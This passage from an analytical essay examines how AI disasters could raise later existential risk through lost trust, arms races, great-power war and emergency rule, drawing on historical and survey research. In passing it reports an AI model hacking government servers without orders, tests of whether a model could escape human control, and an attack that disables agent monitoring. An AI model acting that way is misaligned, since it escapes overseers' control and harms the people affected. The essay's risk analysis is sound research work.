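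If the explanation is right, the political damage from an AI disaster would depend heavily on who seemed to be at fault. The outage could look much like a banking crisis, especially if regulators had approved the agents and the government then rescued the company that made them. People might at first see the pandemic as an attack from outside, and become angrier once they learned how much a commercial AI service had helped the attackers.

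Trust between ordinary people may take much longer to recover. Nobody surveyed trust in 1918, so Aassve and colleagues estimated it from the descendants of migrants, assuming that parents pass some of their attitudes on to their children. They used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans for decades whether most people can be trusted. For each of 18 countries of origin, they compared people whose ancestors probably left before the influenza pandemic with those whose ancestors probably left afterward. If the pandemic damaged trust, the difference should be largest for the countries where the most people died.

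The researchers found that for every additional influenza death per 1,000 inhabitants, trust was 1.4 percentage points lower among the descendants of the later migrants. The effect was 2.2 points in countries that had stayed neutral in the war. They suggest this was because newspapers there were free to report how bad the pandemic was, while wartime censors elsewhere hid it.

The method is indirect, because the researchers had to use birth dates and an assumed 25 years per generation to estimate when each family migrated. Eighteen countries is also a small sample, and the people who left a country after 1918 may have differed from earlier migrants for reasons unrelated to influenza. If the result is correct, though, part of the damage lasted for generations. If repair takes 50 years, the model gives a 63% chance of another shock before it is complete. But slightly lower trust in strangers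 is a mild weakness, and it might matter less than a much shorter period with no working laboratories.

COVID-19 provides more direct evidence, because researchers could question the same people before and after it began. *From rally to reality*, a study of political trust in Germany, draws on a survey in which 7,008 people answered questions about their political trust five times between 2017 and 2023, according to LIfBi, the German research institute behind the survey. The study finds that trust rose in 2020, stayed high into early 2021 and then fell significantly in 2021 and 2022. Strict government measures explain the later fall better than infection rates do. This pattern suggests that a survey taken in the first year of an AI disaster could miss a later loss of trust.

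More recent figures cover many more countries, but are harder to interpret. In a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 43% of people had low or no trust in their national government, and 40% had high or moderately high trust. Only 37% thought their government was likely to be able to work with businesses, unions and others on long-term problems. Average trust fell between 2021 and 2023, then held steady until 2025. Inflation and the war in Ukraine may have contributed as much to the fall as the pandemic did. The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world* also describes a decline that began before COVID-19, so the pandemic can't explain all of it.

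None of these surveys measures state capacity, a government's ability to do things such as collect taxes or run a vaccination campaign. Capacity and trust can move in opposite directions, so a country could come out of a pandemic with better tools for fighting the next one but a public less willing to use them. COVID-19, for example, made many people angry with their governments, but it also left the world with proven mRNA vaccines and experience in making them quickly.

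### When one disaster sets off another

In some cases, a disaster could make the next shock almost certain by stopping work that had been holding another danger back. The repair-gap model leaves this out because it treats the next shock as bad luck. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) analyzes one example, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere, where they reflect sunlight. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped, temperatures would climb rapidly toward the level they would have reached without it, by around 2°C per decade in computer simulations.

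Countries would normally have a strong incentive to keep spraying, but a pandemic or nuclear war could destroy their ability to do so. Survivors who were already growing food by hand as their fuel and fertilizer ran out would then have to farm in a climate that was changing every few years. They would have no scientists to tell them what to plant and no reliable way to get the right seeds. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, though they stress that nobody has studied how well a collapsed society would cope. Two disasters can also partly offset each other. Smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet for a time, although temperatures would rise even faster once it cleared.

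The scenario requires an enormous first disaster. If many countries could do the spraying, all of them would have to lose that ability at once. Baum and colleagues judge that the Second World War would not have been large enough, nor would the First World War and the 1918 influenza combined, because the United States and other industrial countries kept most of their technology. None of the three illustrative AI disasters would clearly be large enough either.

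Smaller versions are easier to imagine. Any danger that people control through constant effort could get out of control if they stopped, and an AI disaster might interrupt the monitoring that keeps other AI systems in check. In the outage scenario, the attack might disable the computers that one company uses to monitor its agents. The chance of a second shock would then depend mainly on how many dangers had safeguards that relied on the same grid or payment system, and the model's 2% a year would be far too low.

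### Whether disasters make institutions stronger

Much of this evidence also supports the objection that people often respond to disasters by cooperating and building something better. Voters rallied behind their governments after deep recessions that involved no banking crisis, and Germans trusted their government more in the first year of COVID-19. Baum and colleagues accept that even the survivors of a double catastrophe might use what they had learned to rebuild a stronger civilization.

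Successful responses can strengthen trust even when the hazard is frightening. Aassve and colleagues cite a study by Flückiger and colleagues, who found evidence that effective containment of Ebola outbreaks may have increased trust in government authorities. Ebola kills a much larger share of the people it infects than the 1918 influenza did, but the outbreaks were small enough for governments to stop. In 1918, authorities closed schools and churches and required masks, but the disease mostly spread anyway. Bocconi University's *The Social Effects of the Spanish Flu* reports that Guido Alfani, one of the influenza researchers, suggested during COVID-19 that a strong government response could lead to "greater unity and solidarity", though he called this highly hypothetical.

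Western Europe's recovery after 1945 is an impressive case of large-scale rebuilding. Many of its cities were in ruins, but much of its skilled workforce had survived. American industry had survived the war intact, and from 1948 the United States sent about $13 billion in aid under the Marshall Plan. American military protection also made another invasion less likely during the rebuilding. In the model's terms, outside help shortened $R$ and protection reduced $h$.

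Recovery from an AI disaster might not have these advantages. After the border strike, most of the world would be undamaged and able to help, if the two countries accepted it. The outage would hit several large economies at once but leave nearly all of their engineers alive, so a strong recovery seems likely. The pandemic is the worst case, because every country would be short of doctors and medicines at the same time, leaving few to share.

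The new strength also has to help against the shock that comes next. Vaccine factories built after a pandemic make a country safer from the next pathogen but not from a war. And the strength has to last long enough to make up for the period of weakness that comes first. In the earlier example, institutions were weak for 15 years, and each shock in that time was 2 percentage points more likely to become an existential catastrophe. With a 2% chance of a shock each year, we should expect 0.3 shocks over the 15 years, which adds 0.6 percentage points of risk. If the rebuilt institutions then cut the chance that a later shock becomes an existential catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, it would take 60 years to cancel the added risk. The rally in Germany lasted little more than a year, so a lasting benefit would probably have to come from new laws, equipment and training rather than from a surge of public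 goodwill.

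## War and arms racing between great powers after an AI disaster

People could rebuild nearly everything destroyed by the border strike, in which one country's military AI mistakenly kills several thousand of its neighbor's citizens. But if the two countries are great powers or have great-power allies, the strike could raise later existential risk in two ways. The neighbor might blame the system's owner and retaliate, and the fighting might grow into a major war. Or the two might stay at peace, but the neighbor's government might decide it needs stronger AI than its rival and tell its developers to hurry and cut back on safety work.

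### Blame and retaliation

The neighbor's leaders would have to judge within days whether the strike was an accident. The government that owns the AI system might have ordered the strike and blamed the system. An officer might have let the system run without permission, or a third country might have tampered with it. The owner's claim that the strike was an error would not settle the question, because a guilty government would say the same.

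Evidence that is risky to hand over can resolve more of the doubt. Suppose the neighbor's leaders start with a 30% suspicion that the strike was deliberate, and they ask for the system's logs. If an innocent government would hand them over 80% of the time and a guilty one only 10%, receiving the logs cuts the suspicion to about 5%, and a refusal raises it to about 66%. But an innocent government has good reason to refuse, since a rival could learn from the logs how to fool that government's weapons. If an innocent government would hand them over only 20% of the time, a refusal raises the suspicion only to about 33%.

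Something similar happened in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had misidentified the building, apologized and later paid compensation, but the Chinese government rejected the explanation. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that a call on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the bombing went unanswered. Angry protests and a long period of strained relations followed, but no war. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists several later crises between the two countries, including the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001, and finds that both sides tried to calm most of the recent ones. So leaders can hold back even when they disbelieve an explanation, though this would be much harder after an AI disaster that killed thousands.

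Military precautions could make things worse even if neither government wanted a war. The neighbor might put its forces on alert and let its own automated systems fire sooner, since waiting for a human decision had just looked dangerous. The owner would see a hostile country preparing to shoot quickly, and might do the same. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that it is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI often meets the second condition, because a system that finds weaknesses in computer networks can be used to repair them or break in.

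During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked Australian government servers without orders from any government. Cory Alpert wrote in a Straits Times column, *US v China* (2026), that the breach raised the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but Chinese officials who found an American model inside a defense network would have much more.

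### Why states fight when both will lose

Anger and suspicion don't fully explain a war, because both sides could usually do better by settling. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the puzzle. Imagine that two states disagree over something worth 100. State A would win a war with a probability of 60%, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. If $p$ is A's chance of winning, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize, the acceptable settlements for A run from

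$$p - c_A \quad\text{to}\quad p + c_B.$$

Whenever war costs anything, this range exists. Fearon concluded that two main problems can keep rational leaders from finding a deal inside it.

One cause of war is private information that leaders have an incentive to misrepresent. Suppose A's leaders think they would win a war 80% of the time, B's leaders think A would win only 50% of the time, and each side expects to lose the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute by fighting. A will then demand at least 70%, and B will offer at most 60%. They could close this gap by sharing what they know, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength. AI makes this problem worse because satellites can count tanks but can't show what a secret AI system can do, and demonstrating the system would help the enemy prepare.

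The other is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot trust its rival to keep a bargain once the rival has grown stronger. Suppose B has an even chance of winning today, which makes war worth 40 to it. B expects its rival will soon have much better AI and a 90% chance of winning. The rival will then refuse any deal that gives it less than 80, leaving at most 20 for B. The rival can promise to give B more later, but it will have no reason to keep that promise. Unless the rival can give B enough now, B does better by fighting today.

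*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both problems to the years before advanced AI, and argues that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of the commitment problem. The shutdown after the border strike could create a similar risk. It makes everyone safer from the system, but it also deprives the owner of a major weapon, so the neighbor is stronger than usual for a few months and expects to be weaker again once engineers have repaired the system. The neighbor could therefore be more tempted to attack before the repair is finished.

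Nuclear weapons strongly discourage such a war. If the damage to each side from war were 40 instead of 10, fighting today would be worth only 10 to B, while waiting could still leave it with as much as 50. *The puzzle of war* also gives nuclear deterrence and the higher value people place on life as reasons why large wars have become rarer. But it includes irrational leaders among the causes of war, and a leader facing crowds who want revenge may not calculate as Fearon's states do. Deterrence would also weaken if either side believed that AI could find and disable the other's nuclear forces.

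### A race to build stronger AI

Even if the two governments stay at peace, they may start racing to develop AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how such a race affects safety. According to the reference entry *AI race*, the model fits any technology where the winner takes a disproportionate share of the benefits and each team can speed up by taking fewer precautions.

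In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

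If everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the two best teams. Say the leader chooses safety $s$. The runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which makes winning worth about $s - \Delta$. Staying behind is worth $s(1 - e)$. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

$$s - \Delta \le s(1 - e), \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

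The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by enmity, $\Delta/e$, capped at 1. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 0.75, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%, even though the technology is no more dangerous.

Surprisingly, information makes the race riskier. If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of $\mu/(ne)$, again capped at 1. With two teams and both $\mu$ and $e$ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. The average capability gap between the two teams is one-third, and when capabilities are public, the chance of disaster rises to 67% because teams that know they are nearly level cut safety the most. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger,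 especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

A disaster could change all of these quantities, and not always for the worse.

| Quantity | What a disaster might do to it | Change that makes the race more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity, $e$ | Raise it after the border strike, but perhaps not after the pandemic if both rivals blame the same small group | An increase |
| The leader's advantage, $\Delta$ | Shrink it if the leader stops to investigate while its rival continues, or widen it if the rival suffers more damage | A decrease |
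| Number of teams, $n$ | Lower it if governments merge or ban projects, or raise it if frightened allies start their own | Usually an increase |
| Knowledge of capabilities | Raise it through more spying, or lower it through more secrecy | An increase |
| Importance of skill, $\mu$ | Lower it if everyone restarts from the same published methods | A decrease |

The model fixes one thing that a disaster would probably change, which is how much governments fear AI itself. We can add this by giving every team $-k$ instead of 0 when the AI fails. The same comparison then gives

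$$s = \frac{(1 + k)\,\Delta}{e},$$

so fear of failure works against enmity. In the example, the border strike raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. If it also raises $k$ from 0 to 0.5, the two effects cancel exactly and the chance of disaster stays at 40%. If $k$ rises to 1, the chance falls to 20%. The race becomes safer only if $1 + k$ grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

This is one reason to expect different results from different disasters. The pandemic would make both governments fear AI without giving either much new reason to hate the other. The border strike might frighten them too, but many people in the neighboring country would probably conclude that the danger was the enemy's AI and that their own country needed better AI. After the outage, the reaction would depend largely on whose agents had caused it.

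In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modeled a population of developers who tend to copy the most successful strategy. They found that private and common interests conflict only under certain combinations of risk and time needed to win the race, so imposing strict rules in every case could do more harm than good. A disaster that set AI back ten years would change both the time needed to win and the level of hostility. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield treat safety as a collective action problem. They argue that cooperation is easier when developers trust one another, share both gains and losses, and have little to gain from cheating or to lose if a rival cheats. A disaster makes the shared losses easier to see, but it may also destroy the trust that cooperation needs.

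The finding about information is the one most likely to mislead a government, because it concerns knowledge of capabilities in a contest where the teams cannot make agreements. If the teams can make agreements, each needs to know whether the other is complying, and secrecy would make that impossible.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think threats could restrain an arms race if states don't trust each other enough to hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert interference in training, then launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally bomb them.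 Since every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centers far from cities and allow some inspection.

In Fearon's terms, MAIM offers a way around the commitment problem, because a state that fears a permanent loss of power can stop its rival's project without starting a full war. This only works if sabotage is less damaging than war and does stop the project.

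Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organization RAND questioned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) whether sabotage would be reliable and whether an attack on a nuclear power's territory would stay limited. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first on uncertain intelligence, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see. David Abecassis argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposed trigger is too vague and may come too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states can clarify their thresholds, that large projects are hard to hide from intelligence agencies, and that the alternatives are worse.

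This debate mostly leaves aside how a disaster would test the proposal. If states routinely threaten to sabotage each other's AI, an accident looks like an attack. After the outage, investigators would need weeks to find out why the agents damaged power grids and payment systems, and meanwhile officials would have an obvious foreign suspect. A saboteur could also pass its work off as an accident. States that had just suffered an attack, or thought they had, would have good reason to move their next projects underground or spread them over many sites, which would weaken the threat of sabotage.

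The pandemic might strengthen deterrence instead. Governments that had seen AI help kill millions would be more willing to stop a reckless project, and their threats would be easier to believe. But MAIM restrains states' bids for dominance, and it would do little about a small group using an existing AI service.

### Estimates of great-power war

In *Great power war* (2023), a profile for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare estimated about a one-in-three chance of a new war between great powers over roughly the next 30 years. Clare's best guess for the chance that war would cause an existential catastrophe over the next century was between 0.05% and 2%. The fortyfold range is reasonable, because there has never been a full-scale war between nuclear powers.

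Decades of peace narrow the range less than one might hope. Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), found that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it was statistically distinguishable from good luck. Nuclear weapons and trade may have made war less likely, but we can't tell from the record of wars alone.

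Ord's figure for great-power war, about one in sixty, is near the top of Clare's range, but it also includes harm from the mere threat of war.

A rough calculation with Clare's numbers shows why the difference matters. If the yearly risk stays constant, a one-in-three chance of war over 30 years is about a three-in-four chance over a century. Dividing Clare's existential risk by that chance gives a risk of roughly 0.07% to 2.7% in a century that has such a war. A border strike that raised the chance of war by five percentage points would therefore add between about 0.003 and 0.14 percentage points of existential risk. A strike that caused no war but made the race for advanced AI a tenth more dangerous would add about one percentage point, based on Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that AI that does not share human values poses an existential risk of about one in ten this century.

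Both the five-point and the one-tenth increases in that comparison are invented, and a future war could be much worse than Clare estimates. Fighting would also probably end safety work on both sides, so the two effects overlap. Still, war would have to be far more likely or far more dangerous than assumed here to matter as much as the race, because Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is already so high. An AI disaster might therefore do most of its harm through the race, even if diplomacy kept a tense peace.

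### The talks between the United States and China in 2026

Several of these dangers would shrink if the rivals could reach each other quickly and had some reason to believe what they heard. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to the official Chinese list of results, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to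 tell the other.

New equipment alone is unlikely to help much. The two governments announced a secure link between their presidents in 1998 and also have a Defense Telephone Link. Yet *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* records that calls went unanswered in 1999 and again after the 2001 collision. China left the defense link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. A call on that link requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for a fast-moving failure. By contrast, War on the Rocks reports that Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

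An AI channel could improve on the older links if technical staff ran it and the governments had agreed beforehand what to send. After the border strike, a specialist might confirm within an hour that the owner had shut the system down, and later provide a limited set of logs. Because sharing logs involves a sacrifice, they would be more credible evidence than a presidential statement. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing arrangement modeled partly on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. It argues from precedent that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see a practical benefit.

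The next round of talks, in Shenzhen in November, produced little detail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Thorbecke called the agreement the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China's account had one line on the AI talks, which mentioned closer communication and keeping AI under human control.

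A rule that humans approve major strikes would probably prevent some accidents, although an officer relying on the same faulty data might approve the strike anyway. The rule could also make it harder for a country to convince its neighbor that a machine attacked without human approval, because both would have promised that a person approves every major attack. The attacking country must then admit that it broke its promise, or the neighbor will conclude that a person chose to kill its citizens. Both governments need a procedure for admitting such failures, and neither has announced one.

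The talks did even less to slow the race. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. This may be sensible policy, but a government that thinks this way before a disaster could easily reach the same conclusion after one.

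### Could shared danger produce cooperation?

The case for optimism is that neither government wants a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries now take the most extreme risks seriously, and suggests that they begin with how to test models for them. Thorbecke points out that Chinese leaders are intensely concerned with control and have little reason to tolerate machines that could threaten the Communist Party's power. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, includes the risk of losing control of AI.

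Chinese companies have also begun to change their safety practices. An analysis that Thorbecke cites found that only 3.6% of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests for extreme risks, and DeepSeek has hired a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. These steps are modest, but they give engineers in the two countries something concrete to compare after an accident.

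Suspicion could still stop great powers from acting on a shared interest. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a warning from a social media account linked to Chinese state television that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. After a disaster, the country that had suffered less would be asked to stop just as it was gaining an advantage. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Such a pact would depend on verification instead of trust, which is an improvement only if somebody can verify the constraints.

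Nuclear arms control shows how much depends on verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963, the disagreement between Washington and Moscow over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many inspections a year each would accept on its own soil. The Soviet Union offered up to three, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside. Underground testing continued. Like an underground test, an AI training run in an ordinary-looking building is hard to detect from outside.

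The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both countries into that agreement and led to the Moscow hotline. But Soviet leaders also concluded from their retreat in Cuba that they must never again negotiate from weakness. By the end of the decade they had expanded their force of intercontinental missiles from a few dozen to more than a thousand.

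## Emergency powers and lasting authoritarian rule

A government that fears its rivals after an AI disaster also has a reason to tighten control at home. This could lead to an existential catastrophe in four steps. First, frightened people demand protection, and the government takes emergency powers to provide it. Second, the powers outlast the emergency. Third, leaders use them to weaken the courts, the press and the opposition. Fourth, the regime becomes impossible to remove.

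Of the steps from emergency to dictatorship to permanent dictatorship, only the last is an existential catastrophe, and only if the regime controls the whole world or enough of it that no outsider can overthrow it. A dictatorship in one country leaves other societies free to develop, and perhaps to help its citizens later. The evidence also gets weaker with each step. Governments have declared hundreds of emergencies, and some ended in dictatorship, but no dictatorship has yet proved permanent.

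### From disaster to emergency rule

In a state of emergency, the executive can act with less approval from parliament and the courts, and can usually suspend some civil rights. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for states of emergency, and 99 governments declared one during the first wave of COVID-19. Fear makes many citizens more willing to accept emergency measures. If AI agents shut down the power grid and the payment system, the government would very likely declare an emergency.

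*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments are more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil when the country is also in an economic crisis. The outage could easily cause both, because people who cannot buy food or withdraw their savings may riot. The paper also found signs that constitutional limits affect even governments that took power in military coups.

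### The ratchet effect

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, gives the best-known account of why powers outlast a crisis. Higgs argued that government expands during a war or depression and shrinks afterward, but not back to its original size, so it is already larger when the next crisis begins. He called this the ratchet effect. Part of the explanation is that new agencies acquire staff and supporters who want to keep them, and part is that people get used to the government doing things they would once have opposed.

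The book is mainly about the United States. According to the Independent Institute, the American government was, by conventional measures, three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900. Higgs attributed much of this growth to a series of national crises.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, doubted that crises explain so much. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), he pointed out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also well on the way to becoming larger before 1914. The ratchet was much weaker before the twentieth century despite many earlier wars, so something besides crisis must have changed.

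Cowen's objection shows that governments can grow without crises, but not that they give up all the powers they take during one. Sweden is a more serious problem for using the ratchet to predict dictatorship, because it has both a very large state and a very secure democracy. A wartime tax that becomes permanent does not stop citizens from voting the government out, but a permanent power to detain critics or close newspapers might.

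An emergency may also leave behind a lasting organization rather than a lasting legal power. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorist attacks could damage democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus and a populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that the second and third are the most likely to do so. After the pandemic, a government might create an agency to monitor laboratories and everyone's use of AI. The legal emergency could end within a year while the agency kept its staff, computers and access to private messages.

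### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

The best direct evidence on the third step is *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, raises the figure to 75%.

The two researchers measured erosion with data from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political institutions. They explained the first version of their analysis in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). The data contained 54 cases of substantial decline, and the comparison accounted for other influences such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed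 in 86% of cases.

A 75% increase can still leave the risk fairly low. If 2% of democracies began to decline in an ordinary year, 3.5% would do so in a year with an emergency, and the great majority of emergencies would pass without lasting damage.

It is also unclear how much of the increase the emergencies caused. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but may also make the patient worse. A leader who already wants to dismantle democracy has a motive to declare an emergency. In Turkey, for example, President Erdoğan had been weakening the courts and the press for years before the failed coup of 2016, after which his government used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and fire more than 140,000. Some of the 75% increase therefore reflects the kind of government that declares emergencies. Similarly, some of the danger that seems to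 follow from an AI disaster may come from the bad government that allowed it.

Natural disasters provide a better test because leaders can't cause events such as earthquakes. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) examined 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and found that they scored about 0.013 higher on a 0-to-1 democracy scale in years when they had a natural disaster. One reason may be that disasters expose incompetent governments. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico, the authoritarian ruling party had to recognize opposition groups, which then played a large part in the recovery. But the gains were short-lived.

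Outcomes also differed with the reason for declaring an emergency. Rydén and colleagues found that democracy scores rose with emergencies declared over natural disasters, fell with those over armed conflict or mass protest, and did not change with those over terrorist attacks. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* similarly found that in established democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies declared over man-made events inside the country were associated with democratic decline, while those over natural disasters were not.

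Repeated disasters may be more harmful. Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2024), in *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience*, counted the floods, storms, droughts, wildfires and landslides that hit 97 democracies over three-year periods. A fairly large increase in the number of disasters (one standard deviation) made the odds of democratic backsliding almost 1.5 times as high. Prolonged emergencies and repression of protests appear to account for part of the effect. Poorer governments with less capacity to help their citizens were more vulnerable.

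These results are less contradictory than they look. Beacham and colleagues studied only democracies, while Rydén and colleagues included dictatorships, which have more room to improve. The two teams also asked different questions, and a small average gain can coexist with a few severe declines. But Rydén and colleagues associate an emergency declared over a natural disaster with a gain of 0.22 on the democracy scale, which is hard to accept as a causal effect. Beacham and colleagues count a total fall of only 0.10 as backsliding, so a gain of 0.22 would be a major political change. It is more likely that governments that are becoming more democratic also tend to follow the formal procedure for declaring an emergency.

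An AI disaster would probably resemble the man-made emergencies more than the natural ones, because people could be blamed for it. After the outage, the government would look for culprits, and it could accuse foreign agents, programmers or its own critics. The border strike might lead directly to a state of emergency over armed conflict. The pandemic is harder to classify, because it would spread like a natural disease but begin with a crime. Natural disasters can also help dictators. When a hurricane destroyed much of Santo Domingo in 1930, Rafael Trujillo, the new president of the Dominican Republic, used the crisis to consolidate a dictatorship that lasted until his assassination in 1961.

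COVID-19 set off the largest wave of states of emergency in decades. In the spring of 2020, V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* forecast a high risk of democratic decline in 48 countries. Its leading example was Hungary, where parliament had just allowed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán to rule by decree indefinitely. Parliament ended this power in June, but the government later declared new emergencies over the virus and then, in 2022, over the war in Ukraine. Finland, by contrast, ended its first pandemic emergency after three months. Hungary shows how one justification for emergency powers can replace another, but it is weak evidence that the pandemic damaged a healthy democracy. The Israel Democracy Institute dates the country's rapid slide toward authoritarian rule to 2010, when Orbán took office.

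Counting declared emergencies also misses leaders who expand their power without declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute says the Indian government has issued so many presidential orders that they amount to undeclared rule by decree, and has used counterterrorism laws to restrict civil liberties. Some of the regimes that followed an AI disaster would also have emerged without it. According to The New Zealand Initiative's *Liberal democracy suffers its great leap backward*, V-Dem now counts 44 countries moving toward authoritarian rule without any AI disaster.

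### Germany in 1933 and Britain in 1939

On February 27, 1933, four weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, an arsonist set fire to the German parliament building. The next day President Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly and let the police hold people without trial. The government arrested thousands of Communists in the days around the election of March 5. Later that month, with the Communist deputies in jail or in hiding, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament's consent. The decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945.

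Britain's wartime powers were also sweeping. The Emergency Powers (Defence) Act of August 1939 let ministers govern by regulation, and in 1940 Parliament extended it to cover people's labor and property. The government detained some people without trial. Yet Winston Churchill left office when his party lost the election of July 1945, and the act expired in February 1946.

| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
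| Time limit | None for the decree, four years for the Enabling Act | One year at a time, with renewal by both houses |
| Parliament | Already dissolved when Hindenburg signed the decree | Sat throughout the war and forced a change of prime minister in 1940 |
| Opposition parties | Arrests within days and a complete ban by July 1933 | Joined the governing coalition |
| Courts | Offered little resistance | Offered little resistance, and the highest court upheld detention without trial in 1941 |
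| Armed force at home | Police with tens of thousands of Nazi and allied auxiliaries | Police and army under ministers who answered to Parliament |

The courts did little to restrain the government in either country. Germany's Enabling Act had an expiry date, but a parliament with no opposition members renewed it. The British Parliament could still remove the government, and it included members of other parties who expected to compete for power again. Perhaps most important, Churchill's government, unlike Hitler's, didn't want to abolish elections. Two countries are too few to show how much each difference mattered, but the comparison is a reason not to rely on the text of an emergency law.

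Britain also kept a minor wartime measure after the war ended. The government introduced identity cards in 1939 for purposes such as conscription and rationing, and the police went on asking for them until 1952. By then the checks were an annoyance, but Britain was still a working democracy.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

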